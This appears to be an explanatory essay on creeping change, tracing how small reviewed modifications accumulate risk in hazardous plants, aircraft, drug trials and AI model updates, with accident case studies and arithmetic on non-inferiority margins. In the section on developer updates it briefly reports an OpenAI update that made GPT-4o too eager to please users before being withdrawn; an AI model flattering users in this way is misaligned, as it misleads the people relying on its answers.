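# Creeping change: how many small modifications add up in hazardous plants and AI models

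## How changes to plants and AI models are reviewed

Operators of refineries, chemical works and gas plants replace obsolete parts, reroute pipes, raise temperature limits, rewrite procedures and reduce shifts throughout a plant's working life. Most of these modifications are small. The usual safeguard against a bad one is management of change, a procedure in which the site reviews and authorises a modification before making it. Companies that develop AI models also keep changing them after release, and they test new versions before users receive them. In both fields, reviewers usually judge one alteration or new version at a time, and may not assess the combined effect of years of alterations. Safety engineers use the term creeping change for small changes that add up to a significant one that nobody has assessed as a whole.

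### One small modification, from proposal to close-out

*Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, a rule of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, requires employers with large quantities of dangerous chemicals to follow a written management of change procedure when they alter chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures or facilities. European inspectors use a broad definition of change. *Management of Change* (2017), a bulletin from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, defines it as anything, permanent or temporary, that may influence safety. Its examples include a different raw material and the retirement of key staff.

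A minor job on a gas site shows why small modifications are reviewed. *Management of Change Reviews for Small Modifications* (Olsen, 2022) describes the replacement of several obsolete pressure transmitters on a high-pressure gas injection header. These instruments measure the pressure in a pipe and send the reading elsewhere. The site assumed that the new transmitters were like-for-like because they covered the same operating range, so it fitted them without a review. The new transmitters leaked, and their bodies turned out to have a different pressure rating from the old ones. No specialist had helped decide whether the job counted as a change.

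If the site had put the job through management of change, the process would have begun with a proposal. The Joint Research Centre says any member of staff should be able to start one. Before the site makes the change, the OSHA rule requires it to address the technical basis, the effect on safety and health, any modification to operating procedures, the time the change needs, and who must authorise it.

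Screening comes next, to decide whether the job counts as a change and which disciplines must review it. OSHA exempts any "replacement in kind", which it defines as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification". A gasket of the same material and rating as the old one needs no review, and without the exemption routine maintenance would overload the procedure. But a job that someone wrongly classes as in kind gets no review either. The transmitters matched the old ones on range but differed on body rating, which is why Olsen advises sites to let a specialist make this decision for valves, components and transmitters. Most small changes need review by only a few disciplines, but any discipline the screener overlooks will not review the change. For process safety, where the need for review is often hard to see, Olsen recommends a separate form and the signature of a skilled practitioner.

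In the hazard review, an engineer would have compared the new transmitter body's rating with the pressures the header can reach. The site had skipped this comparison because it assumed the replacement was like-for-like. Larger changes need more review. Under *Plant modification / Change procedures*, guidance from the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), a competent person decides how deep the study should go, based on the hazard, the extent of the change, the worst accident it could cause and earlier studies of the same equipment. HSE also warns that a change can affect parts of the plant far from it, so reviewers should consider the whole plant.

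The next step is authorisation. In the practice described in *Introduction to Management of Change*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), qualified people who are normally independent of the proposer recommend measures, and the request is then approved, amended or rejected. Someone outside the review team often gives the final approval. After installation, a pre-startup check confirms that the work matches the design and that the affected staff have been trained. The Joint Research Centre places the final authorisation after this check.

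The site then updates its records. OSHA requires this if the new transmitter changes the equipment information an employer must keep, which includes the piping and instrument diagrams. The next reviewer will start from those diagrams, so an error in them will carry into later decisions. Some follow-up tasks can wait until after startup, but AIChE has sites track them all to completion before closing out the change. A temporary change also needs an end date. The Joint Research Centre wants the operator, after a fixed number of extensions, either to restore the original condition or to document the change as permanent.

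### What a hazard study and a safety case assess

A review of one change starts with that change and traces its effects, whereas a hazard study is a structured review in which a team examines a whole plant, or part of it, for what could go wrong. The best-known method is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which the team goes through the plant's diagrams section by section and asks what would happen if flow, pressure or temperature departed from the intended value.

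OSHA calls its version a process hazard analysis. The team must cover the hazards of the process, earlier incidents that could have ended in catastrophe, the engineering and administrative controls and how they relate, the consequences if those controls fail, the siting of the facility, human factors, and the range of possible effects on employees. Under the rule, any group of interconnected vessels counts as a single process. So while the people reviewing a change to the transmitters check whether the new instrument can withstand the pressure in the header, a hazard study team examines how the header could reach a dangerous pressure, which alarms and relief devices would respond, what would happen if they did not, and who would be standing nearby.

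Such a study describes the plant as it was at the time. HSE lists six stages of HAZOP, from an early identification of major hazards to a safety audit a few months into operation. The full study, at the third stage, works from a frozen diagram, which later modifications make out of date. US employers must update and revalidate the analysis at least every five years to keep it consistent with the current process. HSE also points out that a conventional HAZOP identifies hazards without estimating how likely they are, so the site needs further analysis to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

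A change review can show that an alteration adds no serious hazard to the plant as it was before the change, but that could also be true of a plant that was already too dangerous. A safety case covers the whole system. It is a documented argument, with evidence, that the system's level of risk is acceptable for a stated use. Some European sites must keep a comparable document, the safety report, and the Joint Research Centre expects operators to update it when a change warrants it.

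### How developers update a deployed model

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to produce text. Here, an "update" means any deliberate change the developer makes to a deployed model, from a new round of training to a reworded instruction.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote it after withdrawing an update that had made the model too eager to please. The developer starts with a base model that has finished its initial training and turns it into an assistant through further training, called post-training. The developer first trains the model on ideal responses written by people or by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the developer scores them, and the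 training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

The scores come from reward signals. Separate signals may measure whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, liked by users, or consistent with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of intended behaviour. The set of signals and the weight of each shape how the finished model behaves. An engineer who adds a signal therefore reduces the relative influence of the existing ones, even without changing them. Plants have no close equivalent, because replacing a transmitter doesn't alter the pumps, whereas post-training usually adjusts numerical parameters that many of the model's behaviours share.

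To update a model in ChatGPT, OpenAI tests many minor adjustments to the training process separately, combines them into one model, and then evaluates that model for launch. In the year before May 2025, it released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, all focused on personality and helpfulness.

As of May 2025, OpenAI ran automated tests of the combined model's mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Experienced staff also talked to the model and judged whether its answers felt right. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user. OpenAI used its measurements of hallucination (confident false statements) and deception more to track overall progress than to stop a release. For potentially frontier models, it also checked for severe dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and had testers try to provoke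 harmful behaviour. Finally, a small number of users received the candidate in an A/B test, which compares versions by users' ratings, preferences and patterns of use. In its account of the process, OpenAI did not say which earlier version served as the comparison. It promised in the same document that behavioural problems, including hallucination and deception, could block a launch from then on.

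A developer can also change how a model behaves without training it, by editing the system prompt, which is text that the model receives before the user's first message in every conversation. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the Claude apps' prompt supplies current information and encourages certain behaviours, and that the company updates it periodically. This resembles giving a plant a new operating procedure without changing its equipment. The page for one model, Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), has versions dated 24 July, 30 October and 9 November 2026, all under the same model name. The October version added instructions on doses of children's medicines, and the November version added a long passage on how to help someone decide how to vote.

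Outsiders can follow these edits only in part. Willison (2026, *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*) built a public archive that compares successive prompts, including those that changed without a new version number. He also asked one Claude model about a rule missing from its published prompt, and the reply described further instructions that depend on which features are on. A model's description of its own instructions is weak evidence, but Anthropic confirms that many chats use unpublished versions of the prompt.

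### How often updates come

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record five changes in eighteen weeks to the Instant line, the ChatGPT models that answer without a long reasoning phase. The changes are dated 22 January, 10 February, 3 March, 16 March and 28 May 2026. One altered only the system prompt, and together they span three version numbers, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5. This is a minimum rate, because release notes cover only what a developer chooses to announce.

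A model's settings can also change. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI reduced the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking, a reasoning model, spent on a question at two of its thinking levels. The same update unintentionally reduced the time at a third level, which OpenAI restored on 4 February. The company had reversed an earlier change more quickly, withdrawing a version of its o4-mini model within a week in June 2025, after automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags.

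The pace was no slower in the autumn. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* have entries about new or changed models on 22 and 29 September and on 7, 15, 16 and 26 October 2026. These six entries cover several products, including a voice model and a coding service, so they are not successive versions of one model. Not every entry in such notes describes an update. For example, the 23 November 2026 entry in Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* adds the model Gemini 4 Neon as an option in the tool CodeMender but leaves the default model unchanged. The gaps between Anthropic's successive prompts for Claude Opus 5 were fourteen weeks and then ten days.

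### The argument for drift

When a product changes this often, it matters which earlier version reviewers compare it with. With a rolling baseline, they judge each version against the one just before it, so they compare version seven with version six. With a fixed baseline, they judge each new version against the same earlier one, such as the last version that someone fully assessed. If that was version one, they compare version seven with version one.

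The argument that review against a rolling baseline lets risk drift upwards has four premises.

1. Reviewers compare each change only with the version before it.
2. Each comparison lets small losses of safety through, because the reviewers tolerate them or fail to detect them.
3. The losses accumulate or interact instead of cancelling.
4. No later check compares the whole system with what the reviewers first accepted.

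From these it follows that risk can pass the accepted level although no single step took it there.

The third premise covers two mechanisms, accumulation and interaction. In accumulation, many changes each weaken the same safety property a little, as when every update makes a model slightly more likely to agree with a false claim. In interaction, changes that are harmless separately are harmful together. Suppose a site fits a slower shut-off valve, which is safe at the current flow, and two years later raises the flow through the same pipe to a level that would have been safe with the original valve. A reviewer who tests the whole plant after the second change might notice the problem, even with a rolling baseline, but one who examines only the increase in flow and assumes the original valve is still in place will not.

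The premises also need different kinds of evidence. The first and fourth concern what reviewers do, so procedures and investigation reports can confirm or refute them. The second depends on how large a loss reviewers will accept and how small a loss their tests can detect. The third concerns the systems themselves. If improvements regularly make up for earlier losses, a plant or a model could go through hundreds of loosely reviewed changes without becoming more dangerous.

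## Creeping change and the accidents that show it

Accident investigations supply much of the evidence that small modifications can add up to a disaster. A thorough investigation records what a site changed, who reviewed each change and what they compared it with, which is direct evidence about the premises of the drift argument. But investigators begin with a disaster and work backwards, which limits how far their findings generalise.

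### What counts as creeping change

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) drew attention to creeping change when it inspected how operators managed ageing oil and gas platforms and found that the industry had insufficient systems for dealing with it. *Creeping Changes* (Goff, Wilday and Holroyd, 2015) draws on those inspections and on workshops with operators. It defines creeping change as small changes that often go unnoticed and come so gradually that no hazard study has covered them. The Energy Institute's *Guidance on applying a creeping change hazard identification (CCHAZID) methodology* (2017) gives almost the same definition and describes the changes as "gradual in nature, unseen and not planned".

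Read strictly, these definitions leave out the buildup of changes that were each planned and reviewed. When a site replaces a valve under management of change, it plans the job and at least one reviewer sees it. After two hundred such jobs, the plant may differ from the original as much as if it had corroded for ten years, and perhaps nobody has assessed the total. This omission matters for AI models too, because their updates are also deliberate.

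Goff and colleagues warn that several management of change reviews can cause creeping change, by interacting with each other or with other creeping changes, if the reviewers do not examine the effects carefully. The Energy Institute recommends its method for ageing plant and also for any plant with "many or compound changes". So the essential feature of creeping change is that nobody has assessed the changes as a whole, whether or not anyone saw or approved the individual steps.

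Temporary fixes show how approved steps can pile up. When a safety barrier such as a fire pump is out of action, an offshore operator writes an operational risk assessment to justify running without it for a while. A single assessment may be sound, but people at the workshops described platforms with several in force at once, some used in place of repairs because spare parts no longer existed. Goff and colleagues say the combined effect can be hard to assess.

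They also describe cranes that needed repair to keep their rating for lifting people. Instead of repairing them, operators lowered the rating so that the cranes no longer carried people. This removed the danger of lifting someone with a worn crane, but it also removed a way of transferring people from the rig to another vessel, which became a problem when people needed to leave.

### Decay that nobody acts on

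Offshore platforms have a temporary refuge, a shelter that should protect the crew from fire and keep out flammable gas for up to an hour. HSE's inspectors found one whose supporting structure had corroded so badly that it could not carry its own weight, and someone had propped it up on blocks. Gas would have entered the shelter faster than the designers intended. Goff and colleagues point out that nobody would have installed a refuge in that condition. But a change review starts when someone proposes a change, so the corrosion never triggered one.

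On another installation, a scaffolding pole stood directly in front of a deluge nozzle, which sprays water on a pressure vessel during a fire. Unlike the rust, the pole was a deliberate and sudden change. It became a creeping change by staying up, since scaffolding on ageing platforms can become semi-permanent. An end date would deal with this, but only if someone recognises that a scaffold in front of a nozzle changes the fire protection.

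Corroded walkways show why inspection alone may not stop decay. A grating with harmless surface rust looks much like one that will give way under a person's weight. Workshop participants said the industry often lacked corrosion limits, so there was no agreed point at which someone had to act. Without a limit, an inspector can only compare the grating with how it looked on the last visit, and it will rarely look much worse.

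Inspectors found these examples on working platforms, not by looking back from a disaster, so they are less prone to hindsight bias than the accident cases. The examples do not show how common such decay is or how often it causes an accident.

### Standards that loosen: Columbia and King's Cross

Sometimes people relax a standard while the equipment stays much the same. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. *Learning from creeping changes* (Gyenes, 2020) explains that people become so used to a deviation that they stop regarding it as one, even when it goes far beyond their own basic safety rules.

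The space shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. Insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and damaged a wing, which let in hot gas. The shuttle's design requirements did not allow any ice or debris to come off during launch. Yet on Columbia's first flight, debris damaged so many heat-shielding tiles that NASA had to replace 300 of them. It would have been difficult to clear the shuttle for that launch if NASA had known how large the debris shower would be.

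According to Goff and colleagues, who summarise the official investigation, debris damaged the shuttles on every flight. Foam caused most of the damage. Photographs exist for 79 cases and show foam loss in 65 of them. As the shuttles kept returning safely, NASA came to treat the damage as something to repair between flights. It also failed to adequately analyse the trend in foam losses.

Every launch that shed foam violated NASA's original requirement, but looked normal compared with the previous flight. NASA had written the requirement itself, so it did not have to reconstruct that baseline. But debris had been hitting the shuttle since the first flight, so the danger from foam may have barely grown. The Columbia accident is therefore strong evidence that the level of risk people accept can drift, but much weaker evidence that small changes made the shuttle more dangerous.

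A run of safe flights is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose 64 flights shed foam and all land safely. If each flight had a 4.5 per cent chance of disaster, a run that long would still happen about one time in twenty, since 0.955⁶⁴ is roughly 0.05. A long safe record therefore cannot rule out a risk that few people would knowingly accept.

A similar confidence developed on the London Underground. The network had recorded 800 small or incipient fires before the King's Cross station fire of November 1987, which killed 31 people. Staff had come to regard such fires as inevitable, and no earlier escalator fire had killed anyone. The hazard also seems to have grown, because Goff and colleagues say that ageing infrastructure led to more fires.

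### Nimrod XV230: a series of modifications

The Nimrod was a maritime patrol aircraft that Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) also used for reconnaissance over land. On 2 September 2006 one of them, XV230, caught fire over Helmand in Afghanistan about ninety seconds after refuelling in flight. It exploded six minutes later, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had been in service since October 1969.

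A military Board of Inquiry spent seven months investigating the physical causes. It had no physical evidence from the fire itself, but concluded that fuel had probably collected in the No. 7 tank dry bay, a compartment next to a fuel tank, and that a hot air duct had ignited it. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave then led a wider investigation, published as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He agreed about the duct and thought the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, as Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reports.

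Three design decisions brought the fuel and the heat together. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, which reproduces the review's summary, dates them to about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

When the manufacturer developed the Nimrod from the Comet airliner, it added a cross-feed duct, which carried air at about 400°C from a running engine to start another in flight. JPT's *Risk management*, an article in a petroleum engineering magazine, explains that the duct could ignite leaking fuel. It passed close to fuel pipes and ran through the bottom of the dry bay, where leaking fuel could pool. The fuel system also had more than 400 couplings, each of which could leak.

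In about 1979 the aircraft received a supplementary conditioning pack, which ran on hot air from the same system and provided extra pressurisation and air conditioning. The pack added hot ducting and kept the ducts hot for long periods of flight, whereas starting an engine had needed hot air only briefly.

The RAF first fitted equipment for air-to-air refuelling in 1982 and made it permanent in about 1989. The equipment created a new way for fuel to reach the duct. If the No. 1 tank overfilled in flight, fuel could escape through a blow-off valve, run backwards and, as SPE describes, collect in the dry bay.

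Refuelling and the duct therefore interacted, but the duct was already a hazard before refuelling was added, because a leaking coupling could have supplied the fuel at any time since 1969. The coroner said the fleet had "never been airworthy from the first time it was released to service", a finding the Ministry of Defence disputed (AIN, 2008). Haddon-Cave's review describes all three decisions as design flaws. If that is right, a competent review of the cross-feed duct alone should have rejected it, and the Nimrod accident is only partly a case of safe changes becoming dangerous in combination.

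Little evidence survives of what people assessed at each step. An unattributed post in the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)* claims that the remaining clearance records for the original design do not cover how close the hot air system was to the fuel system. The post is weak evidence, and missing records do not prove that nobody assessed this. The engineers who assessed the conditioning pack in 1979 could not have considered a refuelling system that did not yet exist, so checking the combination fell to those who assessed refuelling. The Board of Inquiry found that the full implications of successive changes to the fuel system were not identified when refuelling was formally adopted, and listed this as a possible contributory factor.

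#### Why nobody noticed the leaks

As the Nimrods aged, the fleet's fuel leaks also rose fourfold between 1983 and 2006, to about 40 a year. The fleet shrank over the same period, so leaks per aircraft rose even more. The Chemical Engineer, a trade magazine, reports the fourfold rise as XV230's alone, but 40 leaks a year is far more plausible for a fleet than for one aircraft.

A fourfold rise spread evenly over 23 years is growth of about 6 per cent a year. Starting from ten leaks, that is less than one extra leak the next year. Random variation would easily hide an increase that small, because a count that averages ten often comes out at seven or thirteen. Anyone who compared each year only with the one before would have seen nothing unusual, but comparing 2006 with 1983 would have made the rise obvious.

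Nobody made that comparison. Maintenance staff treated each leak as a separate incident, not critical in itself, and the RAF did no trend analysis. Its policy was to repair faults after they appeared instead of preventing them. Airport Technology quotes Haddon-Cave on the prevailing attitude that leaks were "an inevitable fact of life". Engineers also considered large, old aircraft to be leak-tolerant, but a design can tolerate leaks only if it keeps the fuel away from every source of ignition. Nobody examined the history of duct failures either, although a duct had ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, in 2004.

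The leak counts depend on what crews report, so they are less certain than a single fourfold figure makes them look. From November 2006 the RAF required crews to report every leak. The total then passed 300 in two years, according to the law firm Irwin Mitchell's *Nimrod Fuel Leaks*. That is about 150 a year, nearly four times the earlier rate. The stricter rule probably explains much of the jump, and changes in reporting may also explain part of the rise before the crash.

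#### The checks that disappeared

In 1998 an RAF review team examined the whole Nimrod fleet and warned of low manning, declining experience and a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands. Haddon-Cave's *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction* (2009), a chapter of his review, records that a meeting dismissed the team's concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment".

The Ministry of Defence then gave its logistics organisation a target of cutting output costs by 20 per cent by 2005/06. During the reorganisation that followed, it abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF, and full airworthiness audits and the Inspectorate of Flight Safety disappeared. The fleet had been due to retire in 2006, but its replacement was late, so the RAF had to keep it flying longer with fewer people checking it.

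This supports the fourth premise of the drift argument, because the ministry had removed some of the people and audits that could have compared the whole aircraft with what reviewers first accepted. Haddon-Cave considers the cuts and reorganisation a significant causal factor in the loss. But the older organisation, with its Chief Engineer and audits, had also left the cross-feed duct in place for about thirty years, so it is uncertain whether keeping that organisation would have saved the aircraft. The people who prepared a safety case shortly before the crash also missed the danger, because they assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway".

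The 1998 warning is valuable evidence because it came before the accident, so hindsight could not have shaped it. However, the passages Haddon-Cave quotes concern staffing and resources and do not identify the duct.

### Flixborough: one large unreviewed change

The explosion at the Nypro chemical works at Flixborough in England had a much simpler history. The plant passed hot, pressurised cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, through six reactors in series. In the spring of 1974 staff found that the fifth reactor was cracked and removed it. To keep production going, they joined the fourth and sixth reactors with a temporary bent pipe that had a flexible bellows at each end. They drew the pipe in chalk on the workshop floor, and nobody calculated whether the assembly could withstand the forces from the pressure. It failed on 1 June, about two months after they installed it, and the explosion killed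 28 people.

One competent review of this modification would have been enough. Comparing the plant with its state a week earlier would have shown that an untested pipe had replaced a reactor, so the reviewer would not have needed the plant's history or its original safety study. Flixborough is a good argument for management of change, but it does not show that management of change can fail when each change passes review.

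### Texas City: an old vent and temporary trailers

The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 killed 15 people and injured nearly 200. During a start-up, operators overfilled a distillation column, and flammable material escaped through a vent and formed a cloud of vapour. An idling vehicle ignited the cloud. Many of the victims were in or near temporary trailers that housed maintenance workers from an unrelated unit.

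Goff and colleagues call the trailers a creeping change. For thirty years the site had put trailers in that area during maintenance shutdowns, and nobody had questioned placing workers so close to hazardous equipment. BP's policy allowed trailers within 350 feet of hazardous equipment if a risk assessment supported the location, and this time one was done. But the assessors lacked the necessary competence, and Goff and colleagues also blame confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. After thirty years of trailers there, the assessors would have found it easy to believe the place was safe.

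The vent belonged to a blowdown drum, a vessel that collects liquid and gas from relief valves and releases the gas into the air. Sending the gas to a flare, which burns it, would have been safer. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the accident, found that the refinery's previous owner had replaced the original 1950s drum with an identical system in 1997.

OSHA's exemption for replacements in kind covers an identical system, so a company can replace one under the rule without asking whether an open vent is still acceptable. Comparing the new drum with the 1950s original would not have helped either, because both had the same fault. Comparison with a fixed baseline can reveal drift from the original design, but not that the original was dangerous. The same limit applies to the Nimrod's cross-feed duct.

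Other parts of the site did get worse. Staff had come to treat procedures as guidance, partly because the procedures were out of date, yet managers certified them as complete. The same unit had released clouds of vapour at least six times in the previous ten years without a disaster, and people at the site did not learn from these releases. Goff and colleagues also describe cost cutting and a focus on preventing personal injuries at the expense of preventing a major explosion. These changes weakened the site's defences, but none was a plant modification that an engineer would naturally have put through a change review.

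### Two British refineries

In June 2000 a leak at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland caused a serious fire in the catalytic cracker, a unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products. Nobody was hurt. Of these accidents, it is the closest to an example of small equipment changes interacting dangerously.

The leak came from a T-shaped pipe connection. In the 1950s someone fitted the correct part incorrectly, and insulation then hid it. Nobody corrected the plant drawings. Sometime before 1986, workers altered the nearby pipework and removed a valve, which left the connection without enough support. Gyenes mentions no review of this change. A review that compared the new layout with the drawings would still have missed the wrongly fitted part.

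The third contribution was that staff had to start up and shut down the unit more often because it ran badly between 1996 and 1998. In the eleven weeks before the fire, they tried to start it 19 times and succeeded seven times. Each cycle strained the pipe, and metal that bends repeatedly can crack even if no single load would break it. Investigators concluded that the poor fit, the missing support and the repeated cycles had probably caused the failure together. Nobody had proposed the extra start-ups as a modification, so they did not trigger a change review.

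The company examined why the unit was running badly but never properly implemented or communicated the findings, according to the IChemE Safety Centre's *Key lessons from incidents relating to creeping changes* (2019). The 1997/98 revision of the site's safety report covered the whole unit and concluded that the controls were adequate to prevent a major accident. This later check of the whole did not reflect the real condition of the plant, so the fourth premise has to cover ineffective checks as well as missing ones.

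An explosion at the Pembroke refinery in Wales killed four people in 2011. It followed a single change made more than ten years earlier, when the refinery rerouted a stream of waste hydrocarbons into a tank that held amine, a chemical it wanted to recover and reuse. AIChE's *Effects from Changes May Take Years to Appear* (2023) explains that the site had not documented the practice, and that the new route let flammable liquid collect on top of the amine. Some operators knew this and drained the liquid off from time to time. But the permit for cleaning the tank before maintenance did not mention flammable liquids, and the vapour in the tank exploded during the preparations, probably because of static electricity.

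The rerouting was hazardous from the start, without any further changes, because it let liquid accumulate. For years the operators kept the hazard down by draining the liquid informally. The case is still relevant to the method of comparing a system with its previous version, because that method works only if reviewers know what the previous version was. The people who wrote the cleaning permit relied on a description of the tank that had been wrong for over a decade.

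### How far the accidents support the argument

All these accidents are in the literature because they ended badly or nearly did. Plants that went through hundreds of modifications without trouble do not get an official investigation, so it is hard to tell how much risk a long series of changes adds.

Suppose an industry has 1,000 plants, and 900 of them have a long history of small modifications. Nine of those 900 plants have a major accident, as does one of the other 100. The accident rate is 1 per cent in both groups, so the modifications made no difference, even though an investigator could truthfully report that nine in ten accidents followed a long series of small changes. To show that such changes raise the risk, the investigator would need to find these histories more often in plants with accidents than in similar plants without them.

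The specialist literature does not include those figures. Gyenes concludes from a list of famous disasters that creeping changes occur "with a disturbing frequency", while Goff and colleagues consider their effects relatively uncommon, though potentially devastating. Neither paper gives a rate, and a list of disasters cannot provide one because it leaves out the plants and aircraft that were modified just as often and stayed safe. HSE's finding about offshore operators comes from inspections rather than accidents, but it concerns their systems for dealing with creeping change, not how much that change raised the accident rate.

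Hindsight also affects which events count as steps. An investigator starts with the part that failed, looks for whatever contributed to it, and leaves out thousands of other decisions. The summary of the Nimrod review lists three stages at which design flaws entered. In his 2013 speech *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave listed seven steps over thirty years. Both accounts may be accurate, but the number of steps depends on why someone is counting them. At the time, nobody could have seen the conditioning pack as the second of three steps towards a fire.

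Creeping change can describe almost any accident if it includes hazards that stayed the same. Gyenes applies the term to the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987 after leaving harbour with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. One of her examples is that later ferries had a different type of door from earlier ones, which meant the captain could no longer see from the bridge whether the doors were shut. She usefully points out that this loss of a safeguard never went through management of change. But she also includes the continued absence of internal walls on the car decks, while accepting that nothing seems to have changed there.

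Specialists also disagree about particular cases. The IChemE Safety Centre describes the 2005 explosion at Buncefield, a British fuel depot, as similar in nature to the Grangemouth fire. Goff and colleagues attribute the surprise at Buncefield to a gap in knowledge, because specialists had generally believed that a vapour cloud could not explode in such an open place. A reviewer who knew the depot's full history could have shared that belief.

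Accident reports also tend to leave out improvements, because an investigator who wants to know why a pipe failed has little reason to list the modifications that made other parts of the plant safer. The reports are therefore only a partial test of the third premise, that losses do not cancel. Grangemouth shows that three weaknesses can combine in one pipe, but not whether the refinery as a whole had become more dangerous since the 1950s, because nobody weighed the improvements against the losses.

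There is better evidence that people can overlook a gradual change even when they have the information to see it. The Nimrod leak reports existed before the crash. Before the Herald capsized, several captains of ships that had sailed with open doors had asked for indicator lights, and the company had ignored their requests. People could have counted the leaks and read the requests without knowing that an accident would follow. However, investigators search for ignored warnings only after an accident, and many organisations must ignore similar warnings without suffering a disaster.

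A fairer test would start with a sample of plants chosen without regard to their accidents. Many hazardous sites already have the necessary records, because their change procedures require them to document each modification. Researchers could count the changes to each unit since its last full hazard study and see whether units with more changes had more leaks, fires and failures of safety equipment. They would have to compare units of similar age and type, because old equipment tends to have both more modifications and more corrosion. They would also have to allow for undocumented changes like the one at Pembroke, which would not appear in the count.

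## How small accepted losses add up

Accident reports do not show how often small changes do harm, but arithmetic gives an upper limit on the safety lost through a series of approved changes. Suppose reviewers accept a new version of a product if it scores no more than one point below the previous version on a safety test. Ten updates that each lose the full point will all pass, leaving the product ten points below its original score. In general, if reviewers accept a loss of up to e per update, the total loss after n approved updates can be as large as n times e.

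Statisticians call e, the largest loss accepted in one comparison, the non-inferiority margin. Problems arise when people treat "not much worse than" as if it worked like "at least as good as". If version three is at least as good as version two, and version two is at least as good as version one, then version three must be at least as good as version one. This reasoning fails when there is a margin, because each comparison allows a new loss without counting the earlier ones.

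The total loss from n updates reaches n times e only if every update loses the full margin, e, on the same measure. The actual loss depends on which updates developers propose and how reliably the reviewers' tests detect harm.

### Bio-creep in drug trials

A new drug can be worth having even if it works no better than the existing one, because it may be cheaper or have fewer side effects. Its maker can run a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether the new drug is worse than the existing one by more than a margin chosen in advance. The trial usually succeeds if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference, roughly the range of differences that fit the data, stays within the margin.

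Bio-creep can begin when a slightly worse drug passes a non-inferiority trial and then becomes the comparison for the next drug. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) described the feared result as the approval of drugs "no more effective than a placebo" (quoted in FDA Law Blog's *GAO Issues Report on Non-Inferiority Studies*, 2010).

The margins are wide enough that accepted losses could add up to a large decline. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, collected the margins of 174 trials of drugs and other treatments. Where the outcome was success or failure, the median margin was 10 percentage points, and the existing treatment succeeded in 82 per cent of patients on average. Four successive treatments, each worse than the one before by the full margin, would bring that down to 42 per cent. But a treatment that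 is worse by exactly the margin has only about a 2.5 per cent chance of passing its trial, so four in a row would be very unlikely. Smaller losses are the more realistic danger because they pass much more often.

Gladstone and Vach also simulated each trial 10,000 times to estimate how well the trials keep out inferior treatments. If half of the treatments entering trials are worse than the existing ones, about 36 per cent of those that pass are worse, and if 69 per cent are worse, that share rises to about 52 per cent.

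Evidence from actual drugs is more reassuring. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?*, found results for 63 registered trials and calculated that the new treatments were slightly better on average. Gladstone and Vach later put the average difference close to zero, and cite a study of 170 published trials that found the same. After members of Congress expressed fears about bio-creep, the GAO investigated how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used these trials. Its report, *New Drug Approval* (2010), found that the FDA had minimised the potential for bio-creep, according to *FDA Reviews Use of Controversial Clinical Trials Design* in Psychiatric News.

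An average close to zero suggests that gains and losses roughly cancel across medicine as a whole, but a single field could still decline as each product replaces the last. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, raises this concern about coronary stents and artificial valves when manufacturers test each generation only against the previous one.

Researchers have proposed two ways to keep these losses from adding up. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine prevention, recommends basing the margin partly on the comparison drug's earlier results against placebo, so that reviewers have a reference point that does not get worse with each generation. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* addresses attempts to shorten a course of treatment. It proposes testing all the lengths in one trial, rather than shortening the course step by step and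 comparing each new length with the last accepted one.

### Rules for approving medical software

Drug makers take years to bring out a new generation of a drug, while a software company can release a new version in weeks. In 2019 the FDA proposed letting manufacturers of medical AI agree on an update procedure in advance and then release any update that passed it, without a new agency review. The FDA did not specify the procedure. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) compared several candidate procedures in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device* and asked whether they would allow bio-creep.

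One example is ContaCT, a program that checks brain scans for a blocked large vessel. Its sensitivity is the share of patients with a blockage whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of patients without one whom it does not flag. Changing such a program to flag more scans will usually raise its sensitivity and lower its specificity, so reviewers who insisted on improvement in both would reject many useful updates.

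Feng and colleagues therefore call an update acceptable, relative to some earlier version, if no measure is worse by more than the margin e and at least one is better. In symbols, m(new) ≥ m(old) − e for every measure and m(new) > m(old) for at least one, where m is a version's score. The manufacturer must show this on data it collects after proposing the update.

This rule becomes more permissive as the number of measures grows, because a tiny gain on one measure is enough to allow losses on all the others. If two measures take turns improving slightly, each can lose almost e in half of the updates, or about half of n times e over n updates. If ten measures take turns, each can lose almost e in nine updates out of ten. Reviewers who add measures without changing the rule may therefore allow a wider decline.

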